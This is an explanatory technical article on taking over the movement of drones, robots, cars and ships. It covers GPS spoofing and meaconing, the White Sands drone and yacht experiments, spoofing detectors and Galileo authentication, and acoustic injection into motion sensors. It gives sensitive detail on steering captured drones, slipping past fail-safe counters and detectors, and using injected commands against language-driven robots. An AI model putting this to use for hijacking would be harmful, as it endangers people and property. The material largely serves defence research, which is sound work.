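# Adversarial takeover of movement in robots, drones and vehicles: attacks on locomotion, flight and navigation, and the defences

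## What does it mean to take over a machine's movement?

A drone, a self-driving car or a walking robot moves by running a control loop many times a second. In each pass, it takes measurements, computes where it is and how it is moving, chooses its next movement and drives its motors. Each pass depends on the measurements, many of which an outsider can falsify without touching the machine. Someone who does so to make the machine fall, stop, crash or travel elsewhere has taken over its movement, at least in part. The term covers movement of the whole body (walking, flying, driving, steering a course) and excludes robot arms that handle objects.

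The terms "spoofing" and "jamming" recur throughout the literature. Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as true. Jamming means drowning out a signal so that nothing usable arrives. Neither needs a flaw in the software, because the onboard program can run exactly as written but on false data. Dash and Pattabiraman argue in *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover* that ordinary security techniques fall short for this reason.

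### The control loop

A small four-rotor drone hovering over a field carries an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains gyroscopes to measure rotation and accelerometers to measure acceleration. A receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, calculates the drone's position and velocity from radio signals. A barometer gives its height and a magnetometer gives its heading.

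None of these sensors is enough alone. The IMU delivers hundreds of readings a second or more, but calculating position from acceleration accumulates small errors, so the result drifts. The satellite receiver doesn't drift in that way, but it delivers perhaps five or ten fixes a second, each off by a metre or so. Software on the drone combines the sensor readings (sensor fusion) into a state estimate, which is the machine's computed position, speed and orientation. Every later step works from this estimate, because the drone has no other information about where it really is.

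Planning comes next. A hovering drone needs hardly any, because its plan is one fixed point, called the set point. On a delivery flight, the planner would supply a series of these points and adjust them to avoid obstacles.

The controller then subtracts the estimate from the set point and turns the difference into a command. The usual design is a PID controller, whose three terms respond to the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). If the estimate lies a metre east of the set point, the controller changes the motor speeds to tilt the drone west. The drone moves, the sensors measure the new motion, and the cycle repeats. This is feedback control, and it copes well with disturbances such as a gust of wind. But if a measurement is falsified, the controller corrects for an error that doesn't exist and pushes the drone away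 from its set point.

A learned policy can replace the hand-written controller, and sometimes the planner too. A policy is a function, often a neural network, that maps observations to actions, and engineers commonly train it by trial and error in simulation. Like a hand-written controller, it acts on whatever data its sensors deliver, but it need not compute an explicit difference between set point and estimate, so the arithmetic below does not apply to it unchanged.

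Cars run a similar loop under much easier conditions. A typical self-driving system replans about ten times a second and corrects steering and speed somewhat more often, while a drone corrects its tilt hundreds of times a second. The larger difference is that a car stays upright without its motor running, whereas a drone falls.

Legged robots are in between, though closer to the drone. A four-legged robot is stable when standing still, but when it trots it depends on the next foot landing in the right place. A two-legged robot needs constant correction even to stand. If it is modelled as a pole with its weight one metre above the ground, a lean of one degree grows to about eleven degrees in a second without correction. Motor loops in such robots often run about a thousand times a second, while a learned policy sends them targets perhaps fifty times a second.

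The same false sensor reading can crash one machine and be irrelevant to another. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) compared a drone with a wheeled rover under the same acoustic attack on the IMU. The drone crashed, but the rover was fine because a ground vehicle does not have to control roll and pitch.

### How the estimate absorbs a false reading

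The standard tool for state estimation is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the state from a motion model and then corrects the prediction with each measurement. Drones use a version that tracks many quantities at once, but the scalar form, which tracks only position along a line, is enough here.

Write x̂ for the estimated position and P for its variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The filter first predicts. In a time step Δt at velocity u, the position should move by uΔt, and the uncertainty grows by some amount q because no motion model is perfect:

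x̂⁻ = x̂ + uΔt  and  P⁻ = P + q

Then a measurement z arrives. The residual is the difference between the measurement and the prediction:

y = z − x̂⁻

The filter adds a fraction of the residual to its prediction. That fraction, the gain K, depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the sensor, whose error has variance σ²:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + σ²)

x̂ = x̂⁻ + Ky  and  P = (1 − K)P⁻

Suppose P⁻ is 1 square metre and σ² is 4. The gain is then 1/5, so a reading 3 metres east of the prediction moves the estimate 0.6 metres east. If q is 0.2, the gain stays at 1/5 at every step.

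The filter's low gain protects against random noise, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. An attacker's offset keeps pushing the estimate the same way, so the low gain delays the attack by a few seconds at most. Suppose the drone sits on the ground and every reading is 3 metres too far east. The gap between reading and estimate shrinks from 3 metres to 2.4, then to 1.92, and after ten readings the estimate is about 2.7 metres wrong.

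Real autopilots have more safeguards. Kim and colleagues describe widely used open-source flight software that runs several Kalman filters in parallel, each using a different set of sensors. When a filter's predictions match its measurements poorly, the software switches to another. In their tests, corrupting one or two of the three gyroscopes made the drone wobble briefly before the software switched to an intact one. This redundancy helps much less when one false signal reaches every copy of a sensor, as a false satellite signal may reach two receivers on the same airframe.

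### A worked example

Let the set point be r, the drone's true position x, and let a false position signal add a bias b. Once the filter has absorbed the bias, the estimate is

x̂ = x + b

The controller moves the drone until the estimate equals the set point, so x + b = r, and the true position settles at

x = r − b

*Drones in Distress* (2019), a game-theoretic analysis of GPS spoofing, points out that imposing a false location changes only the drone's computed position and does not itself move the drone. The drone's own controller then moves it in the opposite direction to the false shift. If an attacker shifts the computed position 10 metres east, the controller flies the drone 10 metres west to correct the apparent error.

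Now let the bias grow slowly, at 0.5 metres per second. After a minute b is 30 metres, and the drone has drifted 30 metres from its post while its estimate still shows it in place. (Strictly, a controller with only a proportional term lags a little. If it commands 1 metre per second for each metre of error, the estimate sits half a metre off the set point and the drone covers 29.5 metres. An integral term removes the lag.)

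The movement would be difficult to detect with the accelerometers, because they measure changes in speed and the drone changes speed only at the start. Reaching 0.5 metres per second over five seconds takes about a hundredth of the acceleration of gravity, which is hard to tell apart from the ordinary errors of a cheap sensor. A camera pointed at the ground would be much more likely to detect the movement, but the example assumes that no such sensor contributes to the estimate.

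*Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) proves that, within its model of the drone, an attacker can push the drone any chosen distance off course while remaining undetected if the closed loop is exponentially incrementally stable. This means that two flights starting from different states converge on each other exponentially fast. Control engineers aim for something close to this property because it makes a drone settle quickly and smoothly at its set point. Better control can therefore help an attacker, since the drone will settle just as quickly and smoothly in the wrong place.

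### Denial and steering

A denial attack makes the machine stop, fall or crash, while a steering attack makes it move where the attacker chooses. Which of these an attacker can achieve depends partly on which quantity they target, such as position or orientation. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) links false position estimates to drift, collision and loss of navigation, and corrupted orientation estimates to unstable control loops. Jamming is almost entirely a form of denial, because it removes information without replacing it with false information of the attacker's choosing.

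Denial is easier than steering because nearly any large error will do, while steering needs a particular error at each moment. To bring the drone to a point x*, the attacker must set b = r − x*, but r is internal to the drone and the attacker may not know it. If the drone is flying a route, r also keeps changing. Wind, filter lag and the remaining sensors add further discrepancies, so the attacker has to measure the drone's actual position and keep adjusting b, in effect closing a second control loop around the first.

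Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) forced a hovering drone downwards with false GPS signals at White Sands Missile Range. In *Drone Hack*, they conclude that making a drone spin out of control and crash is not difficult with a spoofer, "but fine-grained ..." They say such control requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time, a model of its feedback behaviour and an estimate of its intended path. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that commercial drones tested in a controlled chamber were still vulnerable, but that complete control required careful manipulation of the false signal in real time.

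Capturing a drone is different from controlling it. Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, count a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually specify its position and velocity estimates. What the attacker can then do with the drone also depends on its emergency behaviour. Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Tractor Beam*, studied four consumer models. Two hovered without GPS when the signal failed and resumed using it once a signal returned, even a false one. Another abandoned GPS after repeated errors and did not resume using it automatically, so an attacker who treated it like the first two would lose control of it.

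The boundary between denial and steering is not always clear. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists four forms of satellite-signal attack on robots: gradual deviation, overshooting a waypoint, a wrong turn and a false arrival. In a false arrival, the attacker manipulates the robot's navigation with some precision, and the robot stops as a result.

### How a false input reaches the motors

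Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) give the most systematic account of these attacks in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). They reviewed 71 papers on spoofing attacks against cars, drones and automated guided vehicles, divided the machine into perception, planning and control, and traced seven paths from a false sensor reading to a dangerous action.

| What the attacker falsifies | Where the error acts | Example |
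|---|---|---|
| The machine's own motion | On the controller directly | False IMU readings bring down a drone |
| The machine's own position | On the next movement | A drone lands because its computed position lies in a no-fly zone |
| The machine's own position | On the long-term route | Small, continuous shifts lead a car to the wrong destination |
| The surroundings | On the next movement | A non-existent obstacle makes a car brake hard |
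| The surroundings or the mission | On the long-term plan | A malicious voice command sets a new destination |
| Own motion, then the surroundings | On the camera image, then the next movement | Needless image stabilisation blurs the picture, and object detection fails |
| Own position, then the surroundings | On where the car looks, then the next movement | A car responds to the wrong traffic light |

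The last two paths need two passes through the loop, and only three of the works under review had explored them.

Xu and colleagues then further divided the machine into twelve functions, such as object tracking and route planning, and found 44 flows from a sensor to a final action. From these they derived 103 attack vectors, each combining a way of falsifying a sensor's readings with an effect on the machine. Earlier research had verified 26 of them, and the other 77 had never appeared in the literature.

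The 77 are possible attacks generated from a model of the system. The argument for most of them is that a known technique should transfer to a neighbouring sensor or function. For the cases that needed new methods, the team built prototypes on recorded driving data and in simulation. The number is better evidence of gaps in the research, where 38 of 48 works dealt with self-driving cars, than of how many attacks would work in practice. The map deliberately leaves out jamming. It also leaves out systems in which one learned model turns sensor data directly into commands, on the ground that they were not ready for commercial use, which is now out of date.

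### What the attacker needs

An attacker can aim a physical signal at a sensor without having access to the machine, but they, or a device of theirs, must be within range and transmitting. Xu and colleagues collected attack distances ranging from 2 metres for ultrasonic parking sensors to 26 metres for radar and 40 metres for GPS spoofing against a car. Equipment ranged from a $20 circuit board to radar gear costing over $10,000. Knowledge matters at least as much as money. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) separates black-box attacks, which need no sensor-specific knowledge, from white-box attacks, which need details such as the sensor's model and hardware characteristics.

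An attacker can also alter the scene by putting a sticker, printed pattern or object where a camera or laser scanner will detect it, and can leave before the vehicle arrives. A sticker costs under $100, though people may notice it. The attacker needs to know how the vision software responds to images. Full access to the model makes this far easier to learn. Without it, the attacker has to test inputs and observe the outputs.

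The third way to take over a machine's movement is to give it instructions, which is possible if it takes spoken commands or uses a language model to interpret words. The attacker has to get the words to a microphone, a camera or a text input. Xu and colleagues cite inaudible voice commands that worked from 19.8 metres. Using instructions largely avoids the difficulty of steering described above. An attacker who changes the destination doesn't need to model the controller or keep measuring the machine's position, because the machine's own planner and controller do the driving.

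The command link, the radio or network connection between machine and operator, offers an attacker the most direct control. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists jamming and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits between the two ends and can alter messages. It identifies default passwords and unencrypted connections as common weaknesses. If the link runs over the internet, the attacker may not need to be nearby. But this is also the entry point where conventional security works, and Kim and colleagues leave it out of their study because operators can authenticate and encrypt the traffic.

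For attacks on sensors, the same team has the best evidence on how often an attacker's requirements are met in practice. They tried to reproduce six kinds of attack, each in a demonstrated version and a worst-case version, and at first failed with six of the twelve. One GPS spoofing attack failed because the receiver also used other satellite systems and the drone's IMU still gave the correct velocity. The attack worked after the team fitted a GPS-only receiver and changed the software settings to give GPS more weight.

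On average, an attack needed 4.4 such prerequisites, including software version, flight mode and surroundings, and the original papers left out many of them. With the right conditions and tuning, eleven of the twelve attacks succeeded. Kim and colleagues then checked 30,059 logs from real users and found that, on average, 57 per cent of configurations met the conditions for an attack. That figure needs some care because the worst-case versions assume abilities that nobody had demonstrated on a physical machine, such as corrupting every IMU on board at once. Even when a configuration is vulnerable, the attacker still has to get within range and tune the signal.

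## How can false satellite signals steer a vehicle, and can its receiver tell?

Most drones and ships, and many road vehicles, get their absolute position from a satellite receiver. An attacker who controls the receiver's output sets the bias b in the worked example above, and the vehicle's own controller then moves the vehicle. The hard part is getting the receiver to accept false signals without raising an alarm, and then keeping the vehicle from switching to another source of position.

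### From signal timing to position

A navigation satellite transmits a spreading code, which is a fast, fixed pattern of plus and minus ones, and a slower stream of data describing its orbit and clock. The receiver slides its own copy of the code in time against the incoming signal and measures how well the two match at each shift, a calculation called correlation. The match is poor except at one shift, where it peaks sharply, and that shift gives the arrival time. The receiver subtracts the transmission time from the arrival time and multiplies the difference by the speed of light, c, to get the distance to the satellite.

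The receiver's clock is cheap, though, and an error of one microsecond is worth 300 metres. So the receiver treats its clock error δ as another unknown. For a satellite at sᵢ and a receiver at x, the measured distance (the pseudorange) is

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − x| + cδ

Four satellites give four equations, enough for three coordinates and δ. The Doppler shift of each signal gives the velocity.

Nothing in these equations identifies the sender. To make the receiver compute a false position x′, an attacker transmits each satellite's code with the delay that a receiver at x′ would measure. With five or more satellites, the receiver has more equations than unknowns and can check whether the equations are consistent. Psiaki and Humphreys note in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that this check detects only carelessly forged signals. If the attacker calculates every delay from the same x′, the equations are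 consistent.

Civil satellite signals are easy to copy because their operators publish the format. Bhatti and Humphreys write in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that these signals have no encryption or authentication and carry highly predictable data. Military GPS signals use encrypted spreading codes, which an outsider can't generate without the key.

The signals are also easy to overpower. They travel more than 20,000 kilometres and arrive with around 10⁻¹⁶ watts, far below the receiver's own thermal noise, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on drones and the defences against them. The receiver uses correlation to pick such a signal out of the noise, and this works just as well on a copy.

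### Gradual capture, or jamming first

Once a receiver has found a correlation peak, a tracking loop follows the peak as the satellite and the receiver move. Psiaki and Humphreys describe how an attacker can gradually capture this loop. The attacker places a weak false peak directly under the true one, raises its power until the loop follows it, and then shifts it away from the true one. The receiver stays locked on every satellite during the attack. But to line up the peaks, the attacker has to receive the genuine signals at the same time and know where the target's antenna is relative to their own transmitter.

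In the cruder method, the attacker first jams the receiver so that it loses its lock on the satellites. When it searches for them again, it most likely finds the false signals, because they are much stronger. The attacker doesn't need to align the false signals with the real ones, but the search takes tens of seconds and leaves an obvious gap in the position data. Earlier researchers argued that a receiver could treat this gap as a sign of attack. Noh and colleagues disagree, because drones often lose satellite signals between tall buildings and some manufacturers program them to wait for the signal to return.

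The two methods also differ in difficulty. In 2012 Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build equipment for gradual capture from scratch with a year of dedicated work. They thought an off-the-shelf signal simulator would be enough to confuse a commercial drone. By June 2015 a working GPS simulator was available as free software, and Psiaki and Humphreys estimated that suitable hardware cost under $5,000.

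### The White Sands test

Shepard and colleagues, from the University of Texas at Austin, tried gradual capture on a flying drone on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter about five feet long and 10 pounds in weight, similar to drones that police forces used. The team flew it as the manufacturer sold it. Its extended Kalman filter (a version for non-linear motion) combined GPS with an altimeter, a magnetometer and an IMU. The drone hovered about 60 feet above a sandy basin, some 620 metres from a hilltop transmitter.

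The false signals captured the receiver's tracking loops at once. The team then added a false velocity and a matching change in position, and the drone moved in the opposite direction.

The Hornet Mini also moved downwards, even though it ignored GPS height and measured its height with the altimeter. Its filter used GPS vertical velocity to predict the next height before the altimeter corrected the prediction. A false upward velocity therefore raised the height estimate, and the controller made the drone descend to compensate.

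The scalar filter from the previous section shows how much of this error an honest altimeter would leave. Let the gain be 1/5, the false climb 5 metres per second and the update rate five per second. Each prediction then adds 1 metre of false height, and each correction removes a fifth of the total error. The error settles where the two balance:

e = (4/5)(e + 1), so e = 4 metres

The altimeter limits the error but can't remove it while the false climb continues. The Hornet Mini's actual gains were different, and its controller may also have reacted to the false velocity itself. In the last three demonstrations, the drone dropped sharply.

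A safety pilot stood by throughout to stop the drone drifting out of control, because the spoofer's operator had to take the place of the autopilot's feedback loop. The team claimed only short-term control in three dimensions, based on the White Sands flights and further tests at the university.

UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this test the first known unequivocal demonstration of a drone takeover by GPS spoofing. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), a trade-press report on the manufacturer's part in the project, describes an unprotected drone in ideal conditions. Both descriptions are fair. The test showed that an ordinary commercial drone would follow false signals, but the drone was undefended and hovering at a known spot in open country.

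### What an attacker can do after capture

In 2014, Kerns and colleagues, who included all three members of the White Sands team, studied how an attacker could control a drone. They consider a drone captured once the attacker can set its position and velocity estimates. The attack is covert if the attacker tries to avoid detection and overt if not. They conclude that a captured drone could end up far from its flight plan without raising an alarm.

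Noh and colleagues are more sceptical about how useful this control is. In Kerns's scheme, a false acceleration in one direction makes the drone accelerate in the other. When Kerns's team simulated it, the drone went roughly where the attacker intended, but its direction kept changing. A drone that compares GPS velocity with its IMU could also detect the attack and stop using GPS. To avoid detection, Kerns's team kept the attack path close to the planned one, but by Noh's account this leaves very few directions to choose from. So a covert attacker can take a drone far off its route, but not necessarily to a particular place.

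### Leading consumer drones away

Noh and colleagues, at KAIST in South Korea, wanted to use spoofing to lead intruding drones away, which they called safe hijacking. A jammer makes a drone hover or land, which is little help to an airport or military base if the drone is carrying explosives. For safe hijacking, the defender would need a system to locate the drone and recognise its model, and a jammer to cut off its remote control. The drone would then be flying a preset route by GPS.

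How to steer it depends on the fail-safe mode, the behaviour that takes over when GPS stops working properly.

| Drone | After GPS fails | Why it follows a false position | Test | Largest error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Phantom 3 Standard | Hovers without GPS, then hovers with GPS once a signal returns | It corrects an apparent drift | 10 field runs | About 19° |
| DJI Phantom 4 | The same | The same | 10 field runs | Under 3° |
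| Parrot Bebop 2 | Hovers, then resumes its route | It heads for the next waypoint from where it appears to be | 10 field runs | 10° |
| 3DR Solo | Holds its height without GPS until the pilot intervenes | It tries to return to its route | Simulation, 15 false starting positions | Under 9° |

The attacks on the two Phantoms exploited their fail-safe. Jamming ended the preset flight and left the drone hovering, and it then used the false signal to hold its position. The attack on the Phantom 4 failed at first because the drone also used GLONASS, the Russian satellite system. The team had to jam GLONASS before the drone would accept false GPS signals.

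The Bebop 2 continued its mission after the interruption, so a false drift would not have worked in the same way. The team found that it always flew in the direction from its apparent position to the next waypoint. When they placed its apparent position 20 metres south of the waypoint, it flew north in all ten runs, wherever it really was. They knew the waypoint in advance, but a defender facing a real intruder would have to estimate it, and any error in the estimate would change the drone's direction.

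The 3DR Solo was the hardest to steer because its fail-safe could stop it from using GPS. Ten times a second, its software compared GPS velocity with the velocity that the IMU predicted. Failed checks raised a counter and passed checks lowered it. When the counter reached ten, the drone stopped using GPS until the pilot intervened. An attacker could therefore send positions that contradicted the IMU only briefly, and had to match the drone's real motion the rest of the time. The attacker would also have to take over the receiver gradually, because losing the signal triggers the fail-safe too. The team tested this entirely in simulation by altering the position data inside the software, so the result supports the steering method but doesn't show that anyone could take over a flying Solo's receiver smoothly enough.

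The tests measured the direction in which the drones flew and did not require them to reach a destination. Over a kilometre, an error of 19 degrees would put a drone about 330 metres to one side, while an error of 3 degrees would put it about 50 metres off. The defender could reduce the error by watching the drone and adjusting the signal. In simulations with two other common route-following algorithms, the defender could steer the drone only along its route or at right angles to it, but could still get it to other places by making it zigzag.

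Noh and colleagues argue that a drone programmed to abandon GPS at the first sign of trouble would keep stopping in cities, where reflections and weak signals cause frequent false alarms. They expect terrorists to tolerate some errors so that their missions succeed. A delivery company has the same reason to tolerate errors, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance.

### A yacht off course

In June 2013, the University of Texas team repeated the experiment on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht whose owners had invited them aboard as it sailed from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off Italy, Jahshan Bhatti and Ken Pesyna transmitted faint false signals from the upper deck towards the ship's two GPS antennas and slowly overpowered the genuine ones (UT Austin, 2013).

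The false position showed the yacht drifting off its track. When the crew corrected the apparent drift, they steered the yacht hundreds of yards off that track, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*. No alarm sounded. The people on board could see a curve in the wake, but "the chart display and the crew saw only a straight line", Todd Humphreys, who led the experiment, told iTnews in *Students hijack luxury yacht with GPS spoofing*.

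The attackers were aboard the target ship, close to its antennas, which made alignment far easier than it would be from another vessel. But a ship is less demanding to steer than a drone. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that outsiders can routinely get a ship's position from radar and that ships mostly sail straight lines between waypoints, so an attacker can estimate the intended track. If the false drift is slow enough, the ship's track-keeping follows it closely and the attacker doesn't have to react to each of the ship's movements.

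A spare receiver does not help either, because the same false signal reaches both. Ships carry spares largely because of the *Royal Majesty*, a cruise liner that ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after its GPS antenna cable came loose. The navigation system switched to estimating position from compass and speed, nobody noticed, and the error grew to 31 kilometres. Later bridge systems show clearly when the signal is lost, but this does not reveal spoofing, because the receiver still has a signal.

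Bhatti and Humphreys also calculated how well a ship could detect an attack by comparing GPS with dead reckoning, the extrapolation from compass and speed that the *Royal Majesty* was using. Dead reckoning can't measure ocean currents, so a slow false drift looks just like a current. The ship has to wait long enough between comparisons for the drift to stand out, but if it waits too long, it may be in danger before the next comparison.

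They considered a case where the ship must stay within 3 kilometres of its track and the crew accepts one false alarm a month. The best interval was about 100 minutes. Even then, the worst attack they considered had a 67 per cent chance of taking the ship past the limit undetected. With a limit of 400 metres or less, the chance rose above 90 per cent, and with 7 kilometres or more, it was close to zero. The method is therefore useful on the open ocean but nearly useless near a harbour. Comparing radar echoes with the charted coastline would help a great deal there, but the two often match so badly in ordinary conditions that many crews don't rely on the comparison.

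### Power and the shape of the peak

The simplest check a receiver can make is of signal power. Receivers contain an automatic gain control, an amplifier that turns itself down when the input grows stronger. False signals add power, so they lower the gain. A detection method published in GPS World reads the gain setting, which most receivers can do without new hardware, and its developers tested it on data from a live spoofing attack. Zeng and colleagues suggest comparing the gain with the signal-to-noise ratio of the satellites. Jamming is likely if both fall, while spoofing is more likely if the gain falls but the ratio stays the same.

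A careful attacker keeps the false signals only slightly stronger than the real ones, and Shepard and colleagues concede that a power meter will typically miss this. They still recommend one because it prevents the attacker from burying the real signals under noise. The real signals therefore remain in the receiver's input, where a second check can look for them.

That check examines the correlation peak, which is symmetrical when the signal is clean. While an attacker drags a false peak away from the true one, the two overlap, and their sum is lopsided or has a second hump. Zeng and colleagues report that one method of this kind detected 87 per cent of attacks in a standard set of recordings from the University of Texas, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

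Reflections cause most of the difficulty in detecting attacks. A signal that bounces off a building arrives slightly late and distorts the peak much as an attack does, and the distortion changes constantly when the vehicle is moving. One newer method distinguishes reflections from attacks by comparing signals from different satellites. It reached a 95 per cent detection rate on one scenario in the same recordings, again with 1 per cent false alarms. Because the recordings cover only particular attacks, these results give little indication of how well a receiver would detect an attacker who knows which check it runs.

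An attacker could try nulling, in which the spoofer also transmits an inverted copy of each genuine signal to cancel it, leaving no second peak for the receiver to find. But the copy must be aligned very precisely. The main civil GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 centimetres, so an error of just over 3 centimetres, or a sixth of a wavelength, leaves a remainder as strong as the original signal. Psiaki and Humphreys call nulling difficult, though Humphreys's group found the calibration problems surmountable in experiments. Against a drone blown about by the wind, the attacker would also have to know the drone's motion to within centimetres.

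### Where the signals come from

Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while false signals from a single transmitter all come from one direction. A receiver with two or more antennas can work out each signal's direction by comparing its phase at each antenna. If all the signals come from the same direction, they are false.

This check doesn't depend on how well the signal is forged, so it is harder to defeat than the checks on power or peak shape. To pass it, an attacker would need several transmitters, each aimed so narrowly that only one of the target's antennas receives its signal. Psiaki and Humphreys think this is practical only when the victim cooperates, for example when a fishing boat's crew spoofs its own tracker to poach.

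Noh and colleagues note that a consumer drone's motors are usually less than a metre apart, which they think leaves too little room for enough well-spaced antennas to cancel a false signal. Detecting a false signal takes less equipment. Zeng and colleagues describe a real-time detector with three cheap antennas in a row, which cut the spread of errors in measured direction by 55 per cent. Larger military drones, such as the American Gray Eagle, carry full antenna arrays that can also suppress jamming.

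### Authenticated messages and delayed keys

None of these checks proves that a signal is genuine, but cryptography can authenticate part of it. Europe's Galileo system does this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which adds short codes called tags to the satellites' orbit and clock data. The system computes each tag from the data and a secret key. Normally a receiver would need the same key to check the tag, and anyone who extracted the key from one receiver could forge messages that all the others would accept.

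OSNMA avoids this problem by delaying the key. The satellite broadcasts the data and the tag first, then the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the data, waits for the key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. A forger receives the key too, but can't use it to pass off false data because receivers reject any new tag made with a key that is already public.

The receiver must also check that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain in which a one-way function turns each key into the one before it, so the receiver applies the function to a new key and checks that the result matches a key it has already verified. A digital signature protects the start of the chain. The receiver also needs an approximate time from another source, because if its clock ran several minutes slow, it might accept tags that an attacker forged with already published keys.

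The European Union declared OSNMA operational in July 2025. Zeng and colleagues list it among the countermeasures for military drones. They say civilian designs rely mainly on software and on sensors already fitted, to limit cost and weight, so small drones are not the most obvious users of OSNMA so far.

GPS has no civil signal authentication in regular service. Shepard and colleagues described a 2012 proposal by the engineer Logan Scott to hide signatures in the spreading code of a new civil signal, which would protect the timing as well as the data. The schemes under discussion then had no dedicated funding and would have authenticated each signal only once every five minutes. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in that time. Scott's idea led to a design called Chimera, which the US Air Force planned to test on an experimental satellite, NTS-3.

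### Replaying genuine signals

OSNMA shows that the data came from Galileo, but a receiver computes its position from arrival times, which the tags don't cover. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and transmit them again at higher power, which is known as meaconing. If the attacker's antenna is at a and the replay adds a delay D, the target measures

ρᵢ = |sᵢ − a| + c(δ + D)

This is the ordinary equation with a in place of x and δ + D in place of δ. The target computes the position of the attacker's antenna and a clock error too large by D. Every tag is valid, and a delay of a few thousandths of a second is far too short to conflict with the key schedule. Psiaki and Humphreys note that the method can work even against encrypted military signals, because the attacker doesn't need to decode them.

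Simple meaconing gives an attacker little control, since it can only make the receiver report the position of the attacker's antenna. To choose a different false position, the attacker has to delay each satellite's signal separately, which is possible with a steerable antenna array pointed at each satellite. If the data is the only unpredictable part of the signal, the attacker can instead read each bit as it arrives, generate a new signal containing it and transmit that with the delay the false position requires. Protecting the spreading code makes this second attack much harder, because the code's elements arrive far faster than data bits and each is buried in noise.

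A replayed signal always arrives late, so the target's clock appears to change when the attack begins. Zeng and colleagues describe monitoring the clock error as an effective check that takes few resources for drones that depend on GNSS. The check can detect smaller changes if the drone's own clock is steadier, but an attacker close to the drone with fast equipment needs only a short delay, which is harder to detect.

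### What a small drone can carry

When free signal simulators had just appeared, Psiaki and Humphreys knew of no civilian receiver on the market that could defend against a state-of-the-art attack. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues wrote that most modern receivers include some basic monitoring for interference. For medium-sized drones, they recommend combining checks against inertial and visual sensors with other defences, such as a small antenna array or a neural network that analyses the signal.

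Small consumer drones lack the space and power for that. The survey recommends light machine-learning models that use values the receiver already produces, such as signal-to-noise ratio and pseudorange. It also recommends basic consistency checks and comparison with the drone's cheap IMU. One such model, built from decision trees, detected 95 per cent of attacks in 2 milliseconds, with a false alarm rate of 4.3 per cent. A neural network detected 99 per cent but took 2.7 seconds, in which a drone at 10 metres per second would fly 27 metres. These results come from separate studies, so the difference in accuracy may partly reflect the test data. Zeng and colleagues also warn that the available datasets cover newer and more complex attacks poorly, and that neural networks can do much worse on signals unlike those in their training data.

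False alarms matter as much as detections. If a drone ran the decision-tree model once a second, a false-alarm rate of 4.3 per cent would mean an alarm about every 23 seconds in normal flight. Its designers would have to make it wait for several alarms in a row before acting, as the Solo's counter did, which would give an attacker the same kind of opening.

In 2012, Shepard and colleagues proposed requiring non-recreational civil drones heavier than 18 pounds to have navigation that withstands or detects a set of standard spoofing attacks. This rule would have exempted the 10-pound helicopter they had just brought down.

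## Can sound, light or electromagnetic interference upset a machine's balance?

False satellite signals send a vehicle off course by changing its computed position, but the vehicle usually stays level because it balances using the gyroscopes and accelerometers in its IMU. These sensors need no outside signal, but an attacker can still interfere with them, because sound shakes their moving parts and radio waves disturb the circuits around them. Researchers use the term signal injection for altering a sensor's output with sound, light or electromagnetic energy, without touching its software.

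### Inside a motion sensor

Drones, self-balancing scooters and phones use micro-electro-mechanical (MEMS) sensors, which are chips with microscopic moving parts. A MEMS accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind and stretches or compresses the springs. If the mass is m, the spring stiffness k and the acceleration a, the mass shifts by

x = −ma / k

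The chip measures x electrically and calculates a.

A MEMS gyroscope vibrates a mass along one line. If the chip rotates at a rate ω while the mass moves at speed v, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways with an acceleration of 2ωv. The chip calculates ω from this sideways movement.

In both sensors, anything else that moves the mass produces a false reading. Most sounds barely move it, but a tone close to the natural frequency of the mass on its springs pushes it at the right moment in every cycle, so the vibration builds up. This resonance can make a motionless sensor's readings indicate violent shaking.

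### How sampling slows the vibration down

A fast vibration can show up as a slow movement in a flight computer's data, because the computer reads the sensor only at intervals. Suppose it takes 100 readings a second, while the sound adds a false signal that oscillates 1,001 times a second. The signal goes through 10.01 cycles between readings. The ten whole cycles don't show in the data, so each reading lands a hundredth of a cycle further on than the last. After 100 readings, the data show one smooth cycle, as if the machine were rocking back and forth once a second. Without this effect, a vibration of thousands of cycles a second should be fairly harmless, since motors can't follow it and it averages out to zero.

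This effect is called aliasing. For a signal of frequency F and a sampling rate of Fₛ readings a second, write

F = nFₛ + ε

where n is the whole number that makes ε smallest. The false signal in the data then oscillates ε times a second. Here n is 10 and ε is 1. If F were exactly 1,000, ε would be zero and the computer would receive a constant false rotation.

The computer calculates the machine's tilt by adding up its rotation over time. If the false rotation peaks at 10 degrees per second, the tilt estimate rises by 3.2 degrees (10/π) over the first half-second and falls back over the next half-second. The controller corrects for this false tilt and tips the machine over.

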